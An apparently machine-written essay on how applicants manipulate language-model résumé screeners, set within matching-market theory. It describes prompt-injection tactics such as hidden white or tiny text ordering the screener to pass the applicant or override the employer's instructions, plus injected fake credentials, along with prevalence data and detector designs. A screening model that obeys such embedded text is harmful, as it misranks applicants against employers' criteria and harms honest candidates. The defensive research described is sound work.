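# Strategic manipulation when language models screen applicants in two-sided matching markets

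## How matching markets work and where a language model enters

In a two-sided matching market, members of two groups, such as applicants and employers, must pair up, and each has preferences over members of the other group. Medical students and hospitals form one such market, and pupils and schools form another. Wages or fees alone do not determine who is matched with whom, because either side can refuse a match.

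Employers increasingly use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the first reading of applications. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a model, or screener, compares a résumé with a job description and returns a score, a ranking or a verdict. Applicants can write for the screener instead of for a person, sometimes in text that no person will see. The weakness, according to Barach, is that candidates write the material being judged and gain from a good result. Paper applications had the same weakness, but a language model, unlike a recruiter, might obey an instruction to hire the applicant that it finds in the text.

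### Preferences and stability

The theory of these markets starts from ranked lists. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, Gale and Shapley (2013) assumed that every applicant ranks the colleges she would attend and every college ranks the applicants it would admit. The rankings are strict, with no ties. An applicant leaves a college off her list if she would rather stay unmatched than attend it, and a college leaves an applicant off its list if it would rather keep the place empty.

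A matching gives each applicant at most one employer and each employer no more applicants than it has places. Suppose an applicant prefers employer X to the employer she got, and X prefers her to someone it hired. The applicant and X are a blocking pair, since she could leave her employer and X could hire her in that person's place. A matching with no blocking pair is a stable matching. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, also requires that nobody would rather be unmatched than keep their assigned partner.

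A matching is stable if no man and woman would both prefer each other to their assigned partners, but a stable matching doesn't necessarily please everyone. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, with three men and three women, a stable matching gives every woman her last choice. It is stable because every man has his first choice, so none of them would leave.

### Deferred acceptance, step by step

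Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists by giving a procedure, called deferred acceptance, that finds one. One side proposes to the other. When applicants propose, each starts by applying to her first choice. Each employer holds the best applications it has received, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to the next employer on their lists, and an employer may drop someone it was holding when a better applicant arrives. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, the held applications become final.

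Take three applicants, a, b and c, and three employers, X, Y and Z, with one place each. Every applicant prefers X to Y to Z. Every employer ranks a above b above c.

| Round | Applications | Employers hold | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b and c apply to X | X holds a | b, c |
| 2 | b and c apply to Y | X holds a, Y holds b | c |
| 3 | c applies to Z | X holds a, Y holds b, Z holds c | nobody |

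The result is a-X, b-Y, c-Z. Applicant b would rather have X, but X prefers a. Applicant c prefers X and Y to Z, but both employers prefer the applicants they have. There is no blocking pair, so the matching is stable. It is also the only stable matching. Since a and X are each other's first choice, they would block any matching that separates them. Among the remaining applicants and employers, b and Y are each other's first choice, so they must also be matched, which leaves c with Z.

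No employer in this run drops an applicant it was holding, so the example doesn't show why employers defer acceptance. A run in which c prefers Y to X to Z, and the other lists stay the same, does show it. In the first round, a and b apply to X, while c applies to Y, which holds her. X rejects b, who then applies to Y, and Y drops c for b. Applicant c then applies to X, which rejects her, and she ends at Z as before. If Y had accepted c immediately, b and Y would have been a blocking pair.

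In the general proof, an applicant who prefers some other employer to the one she is matched with must have applied there earlier, and that employer must have rejected her for someone it ranked higher. Employers only replace an applicant with one they prefer, so at the end that employer still has someone it prefers to her.

The outcome can depend on which side proposes. When applicants propose, each of them does at least as well as in any other stable matching. When employers propose, they get that advantage instead. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the scientific background to that year's economics prize for Shapley and Alvin Roth, gives an example with four medical students and four hospital departments. When the students propose instead of the departments, three students do better and the fourth does equally well, while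 three departments do worse. In the market of a, b and c, both versions produce the same matching because only one stable matching exists.

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reported preference lists into a matching. It is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. Deferred acceptance with applicants proposing is strategy-proof for the applicants but not for the employers. Strategy-proofness concerns only lies about whom a participant wants, not how employers arrive at their rankings. Gale and Shapley mention that step only in passing, when they say their college decides whom to admit "having evaluated their qualifications". A language model that screens applicants works at this evaluation step.

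### Clearinghouses and ordinary hiring

In some markets, both sides send ranked lists to a clearinghouse, a central office that uses deferred acceptance to calculate the match. The best-known case is the American market for new doctors. In the 1940s hospitals competed for medical students by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes years before graduation. They then set strict deadlines for replies so that they would have time to ask someone else if a student refused. A clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), replaced this system in the early 1950s. Roth showed decades later that its procedure was essentially deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing.

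The programme has since switched to an applicant-proposing procedure, which NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* describes. The computer tries to place each applicant in her first-choice programme, then, if that fails, in her second, and keeps every match tentative until it has considered all the lists. According to the American Medical Association's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026), 53,373 applicants registered for the 2026 match, which offered 44,344 positions, and 48,050 of them submitted a certified list. Roth also describes adaptations of deferred acceptance for high schools in New York City and for the public schools of Boston.

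Most hiring has no clearinghouse that collects full preference lists from both sides, and no algorithm guarantees anything about the result. A firm advertises a job, reads the applications, makes an offer and waits for an answer. On a freelance platform, a client posts a job, freelancers bid for it, and the client picks one.

The theory serves as a benchmark for these decentralised markets. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that if workers and firms had unlimited time and freedom to make deals, the outcome would always be stable, since any blocking pair would find each other and make a deal. Real markets fall short of this for practical reasons. One is congestion, where by the time a candidate declines an offer, the next candidate on the list may have gone elsewhere. A screener that misjudges applicants can be another. In the benchmark's terms, if it ranks a good applicant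 too low, she and the employer may be a blocking pair who never discover it. Strategy-proofness is harder to apply to these markets because it is a property of a rule that computes matches from reports, and ordinary hiring has no such rule.

In both kinds of market, the language model screens applicants before the employer ranks them. A residency programme could use a model before it certifies its list. The clearinghouse would then receive only the list, not the applications.

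### The path of an application

An application usually arrives as a file, often a PDF, that stores characters along with instructions for their position, size and colour. A person sees the drawn page. Extraction software collects the characters and generally ignores how they would look, so it extracts white letters on a white background like any others, and the language model may receive text that a human reader cannot see. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of résumés held by the recruiting-software company hireEZ, describes text hidden by colour, by tiny type, by position off the page or behind another element, and in layers that extraction tools read but viewers do not display.

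Some systems pass the whole extracted text to the model. Others first sort it into fields for skills, experience and education, and compare those fields with the job's requirements by keyword or by fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues believe that current products typically sort text this way. Sorting may remove a command that a manipulator hides in the text, because the command fits no field, but a hidden skill is listed with the other skills.

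The software then assembles a prompt, the text given to the model. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a research framework for screening, the prompt assigns the model the role of a job-hunting expert, states the task, lists the criteria and shows a few résumés with their ratings. The résumé under review follows, and the model returns a score with an explanation.

A language model can score résumés one at a time or compare several in the same prompt. The baseline prompt in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) presents two résumés with a job description and asks the model to choose one or abstain. *ConFit v3* (2026), a system for matching résumés to jobs, has the model rank several résumés from best to worst fit. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) required a strict ranking of ten résumés for an IT support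 post. A résumé scored alone can affect only its own score, but in a joint ranking an applicant can also make claims about the rivals whose résumés are in the same prompt.

The employer turns the output into a shortlist by setting a minimum score or taking the top few names, and a recruiter reads the shortlisted applications and decides whom to interview or hire. A person may never read the applications below the cutoff, so a small improvement in score or rank near it can decide whether anyone opens the file. Because a recruiter reads the shortlist, applicants who add text to sway the model have reason to hide it. Barach observes that hidden text must survive extraction so that the model receives it, and must stay invisible to a reviewer who looks at the page. The second condition doesn't apply if the employer acts on the ranking without opening the files.

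An employer's preference, in Gale and Shapley's sense, is the order in which it would like to hire the applicants. The screener's ranking is an estimate of that order based on documents the applicants wrote, so it may differ from the employer's preference.

### Why a model can take an applicant's text for an order

A language model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Training has made it good at acting on requests, but nothing in the computation itself marks some tokens as the employer's requests and others as the applicant's material. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system. The developer writes an instruction to score a CV, adds the CV, and relies on the answer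 as if the two were firmly separated. If the CV contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may act on it too.

Database software once had a similar fault. In an attack called SQL injection, attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever a user types as a value and never as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent and may never have one, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

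Developers can still make the model less likely to mistake an applicant's text for instructions. They can put markers around the text, add a warning that it contains no instructions, or train the model to give the developer's instructions priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats markers and warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary. Barach is more hopeful about assembling the prompt carefully. He argues that an attack requires some of the applicant's text to enter the part of the prompt reserved for the operator's instructions, and that the software around the model can keep it out.

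Whoever is right about that, a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still accept an applicant's false claim to have a degree.

### What applicants do

The tactics fall into five groups, and they differ in what they exploit.

In instruction injection, an applicant includes text telling the screener what to decide. The résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined include direct demands for a favourable result, attempts to cancel the employer's instructions, false notices that the applicant has already passed, and combinations of these. The tactic works only if the model treats the applicant's text as an instruction. Applicants usually, but not always, hide the text; Barach's test set includes a version in which it is plainly visible.

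Data injection means adding skills, job requirements or experience to a résumé in text that machines read and people do not see. The text contains no instructions. Zhang and colleagues found lists of tools, invented work history, credentials, and passages copied from the job posting. About one résumé in a hundred contained hidden instructions or data, and most of these cases were data injection. The practice predates language-model screening, since résumés from 2019 already contained hidden keywords, presumably aimed at the keyword searches of the time.

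Visible self-praise is an applicant's favourable opinion of herself, written where anyone can read it. In rewriting, a language model edits the visible text of an application without adding facts. Fabrication is a visible false claim, such as a job the applicant never held. Barach excludes fabrication from his threat model because he considers it a problem of truthfulness, and no check for hidden text would catch it.

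| Tactic | Hidden from people? | False? | Ordinary job-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection | Usually | A command is neither true nor false, but it may come with a false claim | No |
| Data injection | Always | Sometimes | No |
| Visible self-praise | No | Rarely open to checking | Yes |
| Rewriting | No | No, as long as the facts stay the same | Yes |
| Fabrication | No | Yes | No, though it is as old as the job application |

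Hiding text and lying are different faults, and data injection can involve the first without the second. An applicant who hides a list of programming languages she really knows has not lied, but she has given the screening model text that the recruiter cannot see and so cannot question at an interview. Listing the same languages in visible text is ordinary careers advice. The line between rewriting and fabrication can also blur. A model asked to strengthen a sentence may change "helped with" to "led", which is fabrication whether or not the applicant notices.

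Researchers use the phrase "prompt injection" for different things, and their uses do not match these distinctions. Zhang and colleagues use it for hidden text, with or without a command. Barach uses it for text, hidden or visible, that the model obeys as an instruction. Baxi and colleagues use it for self-promotional text that adds no qualifications. They test a descriptive version, which praises the candidate and would count as self-praise if the applicant left it visible, and an instructive version, which directs the model's decision and is therefore instruction injection.

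## Which lies the theorems of matching theory rule out

When applicants propose, they have nothing to gain from lying about their preferences, and in large markets most employers have little to gain either. But the theorems that establish this don't rule out an applicant tricking an employer into ranking her too high. When applicants propose, this trick can't leave her with a worse match.

### Why applicants cannot gain from a false list

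Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in a 1981 paper that applicant-proposing deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for applicants, and Roth (1982) proved it independently in *The Economics of Matching*. The theorem assumes that rankings are strict, that each applicant takes at most one job, and that she cares only about which job she gets. It covers lists that reorder employers or leave some out.

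Applicant c from the earlier example matches with Z, her last choice. With three employers, she could submit 16 lists, including partial lists and an empty one. None of them would get her X or Y, because X prefers a, Y prefers b, and both of those applicants still apply.

Echenique, Immorlica and Vazirani, in *Two-Sided Markets*, prove the general result by contradiction. Suppose an applicant does better by lying. The gainers are all the applicants, including the liar, who prefer the resulting matching to the one that the truth would have produced. A lemma shows that the new matching has a blocking pair, judged by true preferences, whose applicant is not a gainer. She therefore isn't the liar, so she and the employer in the pair both submitted true lists, and the pair also blocks the matching under the submitted lists. But deferred acceptance always produces a matching that is stable for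 the submitted lists, so the lie cannot have worked.

In one of the lemma's two cases, a gainer gets an employer that none of the gainers had under truthful reporting. The employer must prefer the applicant it had then to the gainer, or else the employer and the gainer would have blocked the truthful matching. That applicant also wants the employer back, so the two of them are the blocking pair.

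In the other case, the gainers only swap employers among themselves. In the truthful run, one gainer is the last of them to apply to her final employer. In the new matching, that employer has a different gainer, who prefers it to her truthful match and so must have applied there earlier in the truthful run and been rejected. The employer was therefore already holding someone when the last gainer applied, and it dropped that applicant for her. The dropped applicant still had applications to make, so she is not a gainer. She prefers this employer to her match in the new matching, and the employer prefers her to the gainer it had rejected, so the two again form a blocking pair.

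The same argument applies to employers with several places, since one can treat each place as a separate employer. The theorem concerns what benefits participants, but people, or language models that fill in lists for them, may still fail to recognize it.

### Why somebody can always gain

Roth also proved that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is strategy-proof for everyone. A small example is enough to show why. Suppose there are two applicants, s and t, and two employers, P and Q, with one place each. Applicant s prefers P and t prefers Q, but P prefers t and Q prefers s. All four prefer their second choice to being unmatched.

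This market has two stable matchings. Both applicants get their first choice in s-P, t-Q, and both employers get theirs in t-P, s-Q. A stable mechanism has to pick one. If it picks s-P, t-Q, P can gain by listing only t. The only stable matching for the new lists is t-P, s-Q, so any stable mechanism gives P its first choice. In applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, for example, P rejects s, s applies to Q, Q drops t for s, and t applies to P. If the mechanism picks t-P, s-Q instead, s can get her first choice in the same way by listing only P.

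Roth's proof uses three participants on each side, because in his basic model every list is complete and a liar can only reorder it. He also showed that the conflict comes from requiring stability. If applicants choose in turn from the places that are left, nobody on either side gains by lying, but only because the employers' lists have no effect. The result may also be unstable. When applicants propose, an employer never has a reason to lie about its first choice.

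Employers with more than one place have further opportunities to gain by lying. Echenique and colleagues show that no stable mechanism is strategy-proof for such employers, even if the employers propose. In their example, a firm with two places offers them to its first and second choices. The first choice therefore turns down a rival firm, which hires away the second choice instead. The first choice later leaves for an employer she likes better, and the firm ends up with its third and fourth choices. If the firm had pretended to want its second and fourth choices most, the rival would have hired the first choice, and the firm would have kept the second.

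An employer can also hide places or agree on a match in advance. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, quote a New York education official describing schools that had room for 100 new pupils but declared only 40 places. Those schools were using an older, unstable procedure, but stable mechanisms can be manipulated in the same way.

### Why large markets leave less to gain

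In a market where each employer has one place and applicants propose, an employer can gain from submitting a false preference list only if different stable matchings give it different applicants. The number of employers that could gain by lying therefore depends on how many have more than one stable partner.

Immorlica and Mahdian (2005), in *Marriage, honesty, and stability*, proved that as the market grows, the share of participants who can gain by lying to a stable matching mechanism shrinks towards zero, provided everyone else is truthful. Their model has n participants on each side. Participants on the first side rank everyone on the second, in any order. Each participant on the second side lists only k names, drawn at random from a distribution that may make some names far more popular than others. The number k stays fixed while n grows.

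P's lie worked because the applicant P rejected displaced another, who then applied to P. But in a large market with short preference lists, many places stay empty, and a rejected applicant will probably reach one of them before the chain of rejections leads back to the liar.

When all names are equally popular, Immorlica and Mahdian show that on average at most e^(k+1) + k² participants on a side have more than one stable partner, where k is the number of names on each list and e is about 2.718. With three names per list, the bound is about 64 people, however large the market. With 15, roughly what residency applicants submit, it is almost nine million, which is uninformative for a market with some 20,000 positions.

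The reassurance that few participants in the residency match could gain by lying therefore comes from data. Immorlica and Mahdian report that Roth and Elliott Peranson examined the lists submitted in 1996 and found that 21 of 24,749 applicants could have changed their match with a false list. Kojima and Pathak report that fewer than one in a hundred of the 3,000 to 4,000 programmes could have gained by shortening their lists or reporting fewer places than they had. Both figures assume that the submitted lists were truthful.

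Kojima and Pathak extended the theorem to employers with several places, and to lies about the number of places. They assume that applicants' lists stay short, that no employer has more than a fixed number of places, that the number of applicants does not grow much faster than the number of employers, and that every employer finds every applicant acceptable. Their proof uses the fact that an employer can do at least as well by only dropping some acceptable names from its list as by telling any other lie. For an employer with three places and five applicants, this reduces the number of reports to check from 975 to 32.

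These results are about the average employer. Kojima and Pathak construct a market in which two popular colleges each have a one-in-three chance of being any student's first choice, no matter how many colleges there are. With probability 1/36, two particular students have the preferences of s and t, and one of the popular colleges can gain as P did. This counterexample refutes two of Immorlica and Mahdian's corollaries about individual incentives. Honesty by everyone is close to an equilibrium only if popularity is not too concentrated. An employer that almost everybody wants may therefore still be able to gain by lying, even in a huge market.

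### What a trick changes

Strategy-proofness compares two runs of the same mechanism in which one applicant's list differs and all the other lists, including the employers' rankings, stay the same. An applicant who plants hidden text in her résumé leaves her own list alone but changes an employer's ranking. The employer also submits the ranking it believes in. Every list is sincere, so a theorem about insincere lists does not apply.

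In the earlier example, a, b and c all prefer X to Y to Z, and the three employers all truly rank a above b above c. Suppose c fools the screener at X, and X submits the ranking c, a, b. All three applicants apply to X, which holds c. Applicants a and b then apply to Y, which holds a, and b applies to Z.

| Participant | Match without the trick | Match with the trick | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | X | Y | Worse |
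| b | Y | Z | Worse |
| c | Z | X | Better |
| X | a | c | Worse |
| Y | b | a | Better |
| Z | c | b | Better |

The new matching is stable for the rankings the employers submitted. Under the true rankings it has two blocking pairs, (a, X) and (b, X), because X prefers both a and b to c, and both would rather be at X. The clearinghouse cannot detect these pairs. The other two employers each get a better applicant than before, so they have no selfish reason to warn X.

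This market has only one stable matching, so neither an applicant nor an employer can gain by submitting a false list. A trick still moves c from her last choice to her first. The theorems about large markets don't rule this out either, because they show that chains of rejections rarely return to the participant who started them, and c can gain without such a return.

### Why the trick is safe for the applicant

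A mechanism respects improvements if an applicant is never worse off when an employer ranks her higher and keeps the other applicants in the same order. Balinski and Sönmez introduced this property for college admission by standardised tests in *A tale of two mechanisms* (1999). They showed that student-proposing deferred acceptance respects improvements, according to *Matching with Generalized Lexicographic Choice Rules* (2020).

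Strategy-proofness implies that an applicant never gets a worse match because an employer ranks her higher. Suppose an applicant is matched with employer F, but after some employer moves her up its ranking, she gets something worse than F. If she now submits a list with only F on it, the old matching is stable for the new lists. She can't block it with another employer, because she lists no other, and nobody can push her out of F, because her position there is at least as good as before. Deferred acceptance gives each applicant her best stable partner, so it gives her F. The false list has therefore brought her a better match than her true one, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

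The theorem that applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences also implies that a trick to rise in an employer's ranking can never hurt the applicant who uses it, provided it takes no money or effort and goes undetected. She can use it safely without knowing anything about the other applicants or other employers' rankings. This property is good for test scores because nobody is punished for studying. But a mechanism that receives only rankings can't distinguish an applicant who rose by studying from one who rose by hiding text in a PDF.

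A trick can still make no difference to c's match. If she had risen only to second place at X, behind a, she would have ended up at Z as before. The guarantee also doesn't cover a trick that changes the order of her rivals. A screener that compares several résumés in one prompt might respond to c's text by reordering a and b too, and a rival who loses a place that way could then take the one c would otherwise have had.

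Roth thought in 1982 that the incentive problem remaining on the institutions' side might be manageable. A college's preferences are more regular than a student's, courts can examine them for discrimination, and a college that ranks by grades or exam scores has less room to misreport. A language model that applies the same criteria to every application might also leave an employer less room to misreport. But applicants can tailor their applications to predictable criteria. The matching procedure doesn't prevent this, so protection has to come from the rule that turns applications into a ranking.

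### When a higher rank does harm

The guarantee depends on who proposes. If the employers make the offers in the earlier example with s, t, P and Q, P offers its place to t and Q offers its place to s. Both applicants accept, so s gets Q, her second choice.

If Q ranks t above s instead, both employers make an offer to t, who prefers Q and turns P down. P then offers its place to s, and she gets her first choice. An applicant can therefore hurt herself by fooling a screener. If s starts below t at Q and tricks Q into ranking her first, she loses her place at P.

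Turkey once assigned students to universities by a procedure that, Balinski and Sönmez found, could penalise students for better test scores. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains that this could happen because the procedure always gave the same result as deferred acceptance with colleges proposing. Cadets in the American army's officer training programme apparently acted on such an incentive. According to *Dynamic Reserves in Matching Markets* (2020), Tayfun Sönmez argued in 2013 that cadets took steps to lower their own priority because the mechanism that assigned them to branches did not respect improvements.

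### Looking worse on purpose

Bailey (2026), in *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets*, studies this behavior as a strategy. A participant who tanks leaves her own list unchanged but makes chosen partners rank her lower, for instance by performing badly in an interview. Bailey's opening example has the same structure as the market of s, t, P and Q, with applicants proposing. If P makes s prefer Q, both applicants apply to Q, which keeps s. Then t, P's first choice, applies to P and is matched with it.

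The same small market thus shows several ways to move between its two stable matchings:

| Who proposes | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Nothing | s-P, t-Q |
| Applicants | P lists only t | t-P, s-Q |
| Applicants | P makes itself unattractive to s | t-P, s-Q |
| Employers | Nothing | t-P, s-Q |
| Employers | s lists only P | s-P, t-Q |
| Employers | s makes herself unattractive to Q | s-P, t-Q |

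Bailey proves that tanking can have the same effect as shortening a list. Whenever a participant sinks to the bottom of the list of everyone she likes less than some attainable partner, the set of stable matchings is the same as if she had cut her own list off at that partner. Someone on the receiving side can profit from tanking whenever the market has more than one stable matching, but proposers never can. For applicants who propose, one would expect this from Balinski and Sönmez's result that rising in the rankings cannot hurt them.

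Hatfield, Kojima and Narita (2011) showed that no stable mechanism respects improvements in school quality. A school can become more popular and end up with worse students, so a school, like an employer in a hiring market, may have a reason to be less attractive to some applicants.

Bailey's results cover only tanking, in which a participant deliberately lowers others' opinions of her, whereas an applicant who fools a screener wants to raise them. The difference is large, because a participant who tanks can't do better than her best partner among the matchings that were already stable. Raising opinions has no such limit, and applicant c got X even though it was not among her stable partners. Bailey also assumes that a participant who tanks knows everybody's rankings and can choose exactly whose opinion of her to lower, but c only had to fool one screener.

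Tanking can also do damage. In one of Bailey's examples with three participants on each side, a woman who lowers herself in two men's rankings gets a better partner, but the resulting matching has a blocking pair under the original preferences. When men propose, however, a woman who profits from tanking never harms another woman, whereas applicant c's trick harmed both of her rivals.

The ceiling on tanking also limits how often fooling a screener would backfire when employers propose. If a higher rank has hurt an applicant, she could profit by tanking back to her old rank, which requires her to have more than one stable partner. Immorlica and Mahdian proved that few participants have more than one in a large market with short lists. In such a market, fooling a screener is therefore almost as safe when employers propose as when applicants do.

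### A fooled screener and a willing accomplice

Matching theorists have studied one situation in which a person's list is falsified for someone else's benefit, called accomplice manipulation, where a participant on the proposing side misreports preferences to help someone on the receiving side. *Two for One & One for All* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2022) considers the case where men propose and misreport to help women, with a no-regret condition that the accomplice's own match gets no worse. In simulations with random preferences, manipulation through an accomplice was available more often than lying for oneself and got the beneficiary better partners.

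Applicant c turned X's ranking into something like an accomplice's list, but X didn't agree to this and ended up with its last choice instead of its first. The outcome is also unstable under the true preferences, whereas it stays stable when an accomplice makes the best misreport for one woman that doesn't worsen the accomplice's own match.

But the falsified lists can look alike. An accomplice's best misreport for one woman promotes one name and leaves the rest of the list in order, which is why Hosseini and colleagues call it inconspicuous. X's ranking also differed from the true one by one promoted name. Someone who inspected that list without reading the applications could not tell whether X had been fooled, had done c a favour or really preferred her.

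Strategy-proofness rules out a gain for the applicant who lies, but not gains for other applicants. Roth gives an example in which one proposer's false list leaves him no worse off and gets other proposers better partners.

### Employers that learn from one another

So far each employer has had its own ranking of applicants, whether or not that ranking was accurate. In practice, an employer often judges an applicant partly by what other employers think of her. Chakraborty, Citanna and Ostrovsky (2010), in *Two-sided matching with interdependent values*, mention that top law schools tend not to hire a new professor until several other schools have made her an offer. In their model, students have qualities that nobody observes, and each college receives a private signal about each student. A screener's score is one such signal. Colleges report their signals to a mediator, who proposes a matching,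 and a college that learns something from the proposal may then try to match with a different student.

This may not protect X, because the low opinions of c at Y and Z reach it only if those colleges share what they know, and they may have reason not to. Suppose only one student has good signals from both of two colleges, and every student prefers the first college. If the mediator assigns her to the first college, the second has a reason to conceal its good signal and try to get her later. If the mediator assigns her to the second, the first sees the match, infers that she is good, and poaches her. Chakraborty and colleagues show that in such a market no mechanism is stable when everyone can see the whole matching.

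If students disagree about which college is better, there may be no stable mechanism, even when each college sees only its own match. In one such case, student 1 prefers college 1, student 2 prefers college 2, and college 2 would most like to have student 1. Only college 2 knows what student 2 is like, and the traits that make her valuable to one college make her a liability to the other. When she suits college 1, that college will take her and leave student 1 to college 2. When she doesn't, college 2 has a reason to claim that she does, to get student 1. The mediator therefore can't rely on college 2's report. If he ignores it and always sends student 2 to college 1, college 1 will make an offer to student 1, who will accept.

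Stable mechanisms exist when all students rank the colleges alike and each college sees only its own match. The colleges then choose in order of popularity, and each uses its own signals and those of the colleges above it. Applicants a, b and c rank the employers alike, so X, Y and Z can use this mechanism. But X, the most popular employer, is the one applicants have most reason to fool, and it chooses first, using only its own information.

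This kind of interdependence occurs in real admissions. *Interdependent Values in Matching Markets*, a study of Danish medical schools, found that rival programmes and the students themselves had information that could have helped a programme admit students who were less likely to drop out. The programmes responded by favouring local applicants.

When an applicant's preferences reveal something about her, lying about them can also influence how employers rank her. An employer that prefers applicants who really want to come will care about her list, which gives her a reason to misreport it. *The Marriage Problem with Interdependent Preferences* (Pourpouneh, Ramezanian and Sen, 2020) analyses a market in which the men's private preferences determine which of them are acceptable to the women. It proves that no rule for such a market is always stable and also gives everyone a reason to be truthful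 once all the facts are known. The theorem that spares applicants from strategising therefore depends on employers not inferring anything about applicants from their lists.

In all these models, colleges may misreport their signals but students do nothing to produce them, so the theory does not yet cover an applicant who can write her own signal.

### Interviews before the residency match

Medical residency matching has a strategy-proof stage, but programmes first read applications and choose whom to interview. Immorlica and Mahdian point out that no student could interview at every hospital. This earlier screening settles most of what can be on an honest list before the clearinghouse receives it.

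The interview can reveal to a programme that an application was misleading, and each side can use it to influence the other. Bailey notes that applicants in the match's 2024 survey often cited their interview-day experience as a reason for how they ranked programmes, although whether programmes exploit this is an open question.

An interview cannot correct an employer's opinion of applicants it didn't invite. In a variant of the example, a prefers Y to X to Z, while b and c still prefer X to Y to Z. The employers' true ranking is still a above b above c. X has time for two interviews, and the other two employers interview everyone. If the screener at X works properly, X meets a and b and ranks them in that order. Applicant a then goes to Y, b to X and c to Z.

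Suppose c fools the screener and takes b's interview. X interviews a and c, realizes that c's application was misleading, and correctly ranks c below a. But a still goes to Y. Since b is not on X's list, c gets the place at X and b goes to Z.

Everyone in this example ranked the people or employers they met honestly, the interviews worked, and the clearinghouse made no mistake. Even so, b and X would prefer each other to what they got. The result is the same whether the screener is a language model or a hurried person. X would not find the error by reviewing its interviews, because it assessed a and c correctly.

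## The case for treating manipulation as a security fault

Security researchers treat a manipulated résumé as an attack on a computer system. In their view, the employer's criteria may be sensible and the model may apply them well, but the system is faulty because the model can follow instructions in the applicant's text, which it should treat only as evidence. If engineers prevent this, the model will go back to evaluating applicants by the employer's criteria.

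Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, distinguish such attacks from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. In screening, the damage comes from calling the wrong applicant a strong match. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the model is allowed to call applicants strong matches.

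Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, describe the fault in terms of authority. Deciding whether a résumé shows that an applicant meets a requirement is evaluation, but waiving the requirement requires authority. An employer might give that authority to a personnel administrator but not to an ordinary recruiter, and applicants never have it. A secure screener would act on a waiver from the administrator and ignore the same words in a résumé.

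### How common hidden text is

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ for hidden text and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. One set of 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025; 1.19% of these were flagged. The other 113,405 came from several applicant-tracking systems, the databases in which employers store applications, and went back to July 2019; 0.91% of these were flagged.

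In the applicant-tracking data, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. The study's abstract emphasizes the rise to about 1.2% in 2024, but the share fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The matching product's rate also fell, from about 1.5% to about 1.0%.

The number of manipulated résumés still rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, according to *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study. Since the rate fell by a third while the number rose sevenfold, the product must have been handling about ten times as many résumés, and this growth explains the increase. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump in 2024 and that fear of detection caused the later decline, but they tested neither explanation.

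Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching data and 95.7% in the applicant-tracking data. The other 140 or so, about one in 1,400 résumés, contained hidden instructions. Most of these combined several known tricks, and in more than a quarter the applicant simply demanded a good result. None contained the computer-generated near-gibberish that researchers use to exploit a particular model. So most of the flagged applicants relied on the model reading text that the recruiter can't see, and few exploited the fault that security researchers emphasise, which is that text can act as an instruction.

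Other companies' counts vary widely. The recruiting platform Greenhouse found white text in 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025, according to Entrepreneur. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). Part of the gap may come from what each company counts. At hireEZ, simple visual rules flagged about 2% of résumés, and a closer check cleared around half of those.

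Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of the hidden text worked, because their résumés came without hiring decisions and they chose not to attack systems that real applicants depend on. A ManpowerGroup executive quoted by Fortune (2024) thought hidden keywords help with some systems, and gave a personal estimate that they account for 10% or 15% of the variation between accepted and rejected résumés.

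### How the detectors work

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first uses fixed rules to flag text that is smaller than 4 points, nearly matches the background colour, or leaves almost no mark when the page is rendered. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and classifies each as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident.

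The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer looks for words that appear in a document's extracted text but are not visible on the page. It gives the rendered pages and the extracted text to a model that can process images, which compares the two.

Both detectors produced results for 62,029 résumés from the matching product. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed manipulation |
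|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Hybrid detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. If the samples are representative, about 683 of the hybrid detector's 793 flags were correct, a precision of 86.1%, and about 558 of the visual detector's 602 flags were correct, a precision of 92.7%. The visual detector sometimes reported visible text as hidden, especially in long documents.

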